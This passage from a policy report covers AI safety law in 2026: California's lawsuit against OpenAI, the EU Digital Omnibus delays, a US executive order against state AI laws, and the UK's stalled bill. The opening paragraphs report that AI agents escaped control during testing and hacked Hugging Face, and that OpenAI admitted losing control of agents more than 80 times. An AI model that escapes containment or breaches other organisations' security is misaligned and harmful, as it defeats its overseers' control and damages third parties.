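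Bonta's two claims rely on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, while removing safeguards during experiments and missing signs that agents had escaped. Bonta also claims that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

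The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count the violations in other ways. A court order would matter much more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its testing environments. Bonta is therefore using general law to seek the minimum standard that SB 53 lacks.

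OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court had ruled on these claims when Bonta filed the suit.

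If Bonta wins on the claim about misleading assurances, voluntary safety promises will carry more legal weight than the companies that made them probably expected. Companies may then be more careful to keep their promises, or make fewer and vaguer ones.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover much of what happened at Hugging Face. The request was a change for a company that had fought SB 1047, though it came only after the attack. On 18 November, California published broader recommendations for legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).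 These recommendations did not change SB 53.

### When governments postpone or attack the rules

Governments, unlike companies, can amend a statute, and the EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028.

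The best argument for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but Europe's standards bodies had missed their original 2025 deadline. Without the standards, a hospital supplier or a small software company would have had to guess what the law required and perhaps pay to redo the work later. The Commission also wanted to cut costs, and estimated that its wider package of digital reforms could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Competitiveness was a third reason. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties.

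Opponents argued that people judged by these systems would have to wait for protection while companies kept selling the systems. The delay also penalised businesses that had paid to comply on time, and showed others that lobbying could move a deadline. These objections are strong, but they do not solve the lack of standards. A short delay tied to finishing the standards was easier to defend than a general pause to protect competitiveness, because a company that screens job applicants in Europe must follow the same rules as its foreign rivals there.

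The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, the ones closest to the companies' promises about severe risks. It also added a ban to the Act, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

On 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws that conflicted with his policy. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also requested a proposal asking Congress to override such laws with a national one.

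Trump argued that companies could not compete with China if they had to follow 50 different sets of rules. The argument has some merit, because conflicting definitions and deadlines cost money without making anyone safer. But California, New York and Illinois had written similar laws, and Congress had passed no federal safety law to replace them. When he signed SB 53, Newsom had defended state action "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

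An executive order can't repeal a state law. SB 53 took effect on schedule, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. Congress could still override both. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a company could have fewer obligations to California for work it does for the Pentagon. According to The Next Web, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out in August 2026 that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

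The United Kingdom, which hosted the first AI safety summit, has not turned companies' promises into law. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In government, Labour repeatedly postponed a bill, and its September 2026 update on AI policy did not list one. Britain's AI Security Institute therefore still has no legal right to test a model before its release. A week after the update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation and a single regulator.
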